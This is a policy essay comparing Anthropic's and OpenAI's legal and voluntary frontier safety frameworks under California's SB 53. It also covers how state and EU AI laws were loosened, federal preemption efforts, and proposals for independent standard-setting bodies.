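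In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says that this document is its framework under SB 53 and explains how it meets its legal obligations. It says the Preparedness Framework sets out its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond current law.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Document for SB 53 | Frontier Compliance Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
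| What it contains | Risk tiers with no binding safeguards attached, according to Gallagher | Risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control; "appropriate" safeguards; and no release while OpenAI considers the remaining risk unacceptable |
| Voluntary document | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework |
| What it adds | Specific safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and public Risk Reports | Safeguards tied to particular ratings, and the clause about careless rivals |

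In its legal document, OpenAI promises to withhold a model with unacceptable risk, a promise as strict in form as the pause commitments that companies have been weakening. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, using what it calls a "holistic judgment", so an outsider would struggle to prove a breach. Forlini reports that OpenAI committed to different safeguards for each tier, but the document doesn't tie any safeguard to a particular tier. OpenAI writes only that it "may" seek input from outside experts.

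Which document the law covers matters in a case like GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project based its February allegation on a specific safeguard in the Preparedness Framework. Three months later, OpenAI named a different, vaguer document as the one SB 53 covers. It may have done so partly to avoid another such dispute, but it also needed a document that would satisfy the European Code, which covers dangers such as manipulation.

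SB 53 may still apply to some claims in the voluntary documents, because it forbids misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. If Anthropic claimed in its RSP to use a safeguard that it had secretly switched off, the state could pursue the false statement even if the compliance framework never mentioned the safeguard. The state would have a much weaker case if Anthropic had sincerely promised a future safeguard and later changed its mind.

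GovAI observes that Anthropic's voluntary Risk Reports contain broadly the same information as the quarterly summaries under SB 53. Anthropic publishes the reports, while the state receives the summaries in confidence.

### Does legal force make companies promise less?

A penalty makes a promise harder to break, but it can also make a company less willing to write the promise down. Suppose a specific safety promise would bring a company $5 million in goodwill, and the company sees a 20% chance that it will later want to break it. With a certain penalty of $50 million for a breach, the expected cost is $10 million, so a vague promise is the better choice. With a penalty of $1 million, the expected cost is only $200,000 and the specific promise is still worth making. (All the amounts are invented except the $1 million.)

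By this reasoning, SB 53's fines are too small to explain the vague documents. Gallagher puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion, so a $1 million fine would hardly affect it. The companies may worry more about bad publicity, months of legal work or evidence that others could use against them in court. European fines are large enough to make a company cautious, and OpenAI uses the same document for Europe and California.

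California's SB 53 doesn't seem to have caused the most important loosening, Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment. Holden Karnofsky began pushing to rewrite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2025, seven months before California enacted the law. Anthropic dropped the commitment less than two months after the law took effect. SB 53 didn't prevent this because Anthropic had put its legal promises in another document. Even if the RSP had been the legal document, SB 53 would only have required Anthropic to publish the change and its reasons, which Anthropic did anyway.

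Some evidence also favours the law. The AI Safety Index notes that five companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. OpenAI's legal document also covers dangers that its voluntary one leaves out. So legal force seems to have led companies to address more subjects while committing to less on each. This is only a plausible reading, since it rests on two companies and no comparison group.

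A fair comparison would set the thin legal documents against more than the detailed voluntary ones. Before 2026, none of these promises carried a state penalty. A vague duty that every large developer must meet could still be worth more than a specific promise that one company can drop, particularly where companies would otherwise publish nothing.

### How the laws were loosened

Governments also retreat under pressure. California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The State Assembly called the bill's successor, SB 53, much narrower and "very light-touch" in a bill analysis. CSIS reports that legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it from the final text.

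New York scaled back its law in a similar way. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text. She and the bill's sponsor compromised on a version that used much of that text. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. New York's law lost its requirement for outside evaluation too, and the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

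CSIS notes that Illinois's recently approved SB 315 requires outside evaluation. If it survives, researchers will eventually be able to compare it with two laws that don't require audits.

The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices. The delay is evidence that a legislature can loosen a law, but it did not release frontier developers from the rules behind the Code, because the duties for general-purpose models are separate.

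The biggest threat to the state laws comes from the federal government. After Congress dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill in 2025, supporters tried to attach a similar measure to a defence bill. The attorneys general of 36 states objected (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

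On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national law that would override the states' AI laws. Gallagher points out that the recommendations contained no federal requirement for safety frameworks, independent checks or minimum standards. SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, yields to any federal law that overrides it, so if Congress had adopted the recommendations as written, the state's rules could have disappeared without a replacement.

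The administration became more concerned about frontier models after Anthropic restricted Mythos in April. According to CSIS, officials considered requiring a safety check before release, but in June chose a voluntary scheme that gives the government early access to participating companies' models.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027, which improved the prospects for a stronger federal law. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged strong AI legislation much more likely, but any bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Democrats could more easily block a bill that only overrides state laws. Amodei's proposals give Congress a starting point, but they come from a company that Congress would be regulating.

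The record of these bills suggests that laws are subject to the same pressures that weaken voluntary commitments. The same companies can lobby legislators, who may fear losing an industry just as a company fears losing customers. Still, changing an enacted law usually requires legislators to vote in public, while Anthropic could rewrite its policy whenever its leaders agreed. A law therefore takes longer to change, whether the change weakens it or fixes its flaws.

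### Who should write the standards

Dean Ball, a policy writer who has advised the Trump White House on AI, thinks SB 53 is arguably stronger for not prescribing standards. As Gallagher summarises his view, the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and technologists should lead. Some of the companies' experience supports him. Anthropic couldn't say in 2023 what safeguards later models would need, and by 2026 it was struggling to tell whether its models had passed a threshold. If a legislature had written specific tests into law in 2023, companies might now be forced to run outdated ones.

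Gallagher accepts that politicians probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but argues that the companies shouldn't write them either. She identifies three gaps in the current laws: minimum standards for a framework are rare or weak, no independent party checks whether a company followed its framework, and nothing stops a company from weakening it.

Audits can check whether a company follows its safety framework, but they don't make the framework stricter. Gallagher thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance framework because the company designed the document to be easy to satisfy. In the chemical industry, outside certification similarly produced no detectable improvement.

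She takes her alternative from accounting. A nonprofit board of experts, overseen by a federal regulator, writes the American accounting rules, so companies don't choose the rules their auditors apply. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed something similar for AI, in which the government defines the results it wants and licenses competing private bodies to work out the technical methods. Such bodies could update a test much faster than a legislature. But they would also compete for the companies' business, so the government would have to stop them from attracting clients with easy rules.

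The accounting comparison is limited because accountants agree on what they are counting, while nobody has an equally settled measure of how likely a model is to escape control. Ball's objection is therefore strongest for capability thresholds and weakest for ordinary governance. In the study that scored frameworks against 65 criteria, the companies' best provisions came much closer to the standard on governance than on risk analysis, which suggests the same division.

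A legislature could now require independent audits, board approval of risky releases and prompt reports of serious incidents without deciding how dangerous any model is. An expert body could then set technical tests and revise them as the science improves.

The third gap is harder to fill, because a law that forbade companies to weaken their frameworks would also stop them from correcting mistakes and give them another reason to promise as little as possible at the start. Requiring an outside body to approve any weakening would allow corrections, but companies would still be cautious about what they first promised. A minimum standard reduces that problem because companies can't avoid the standard by writing a vaguer framework.
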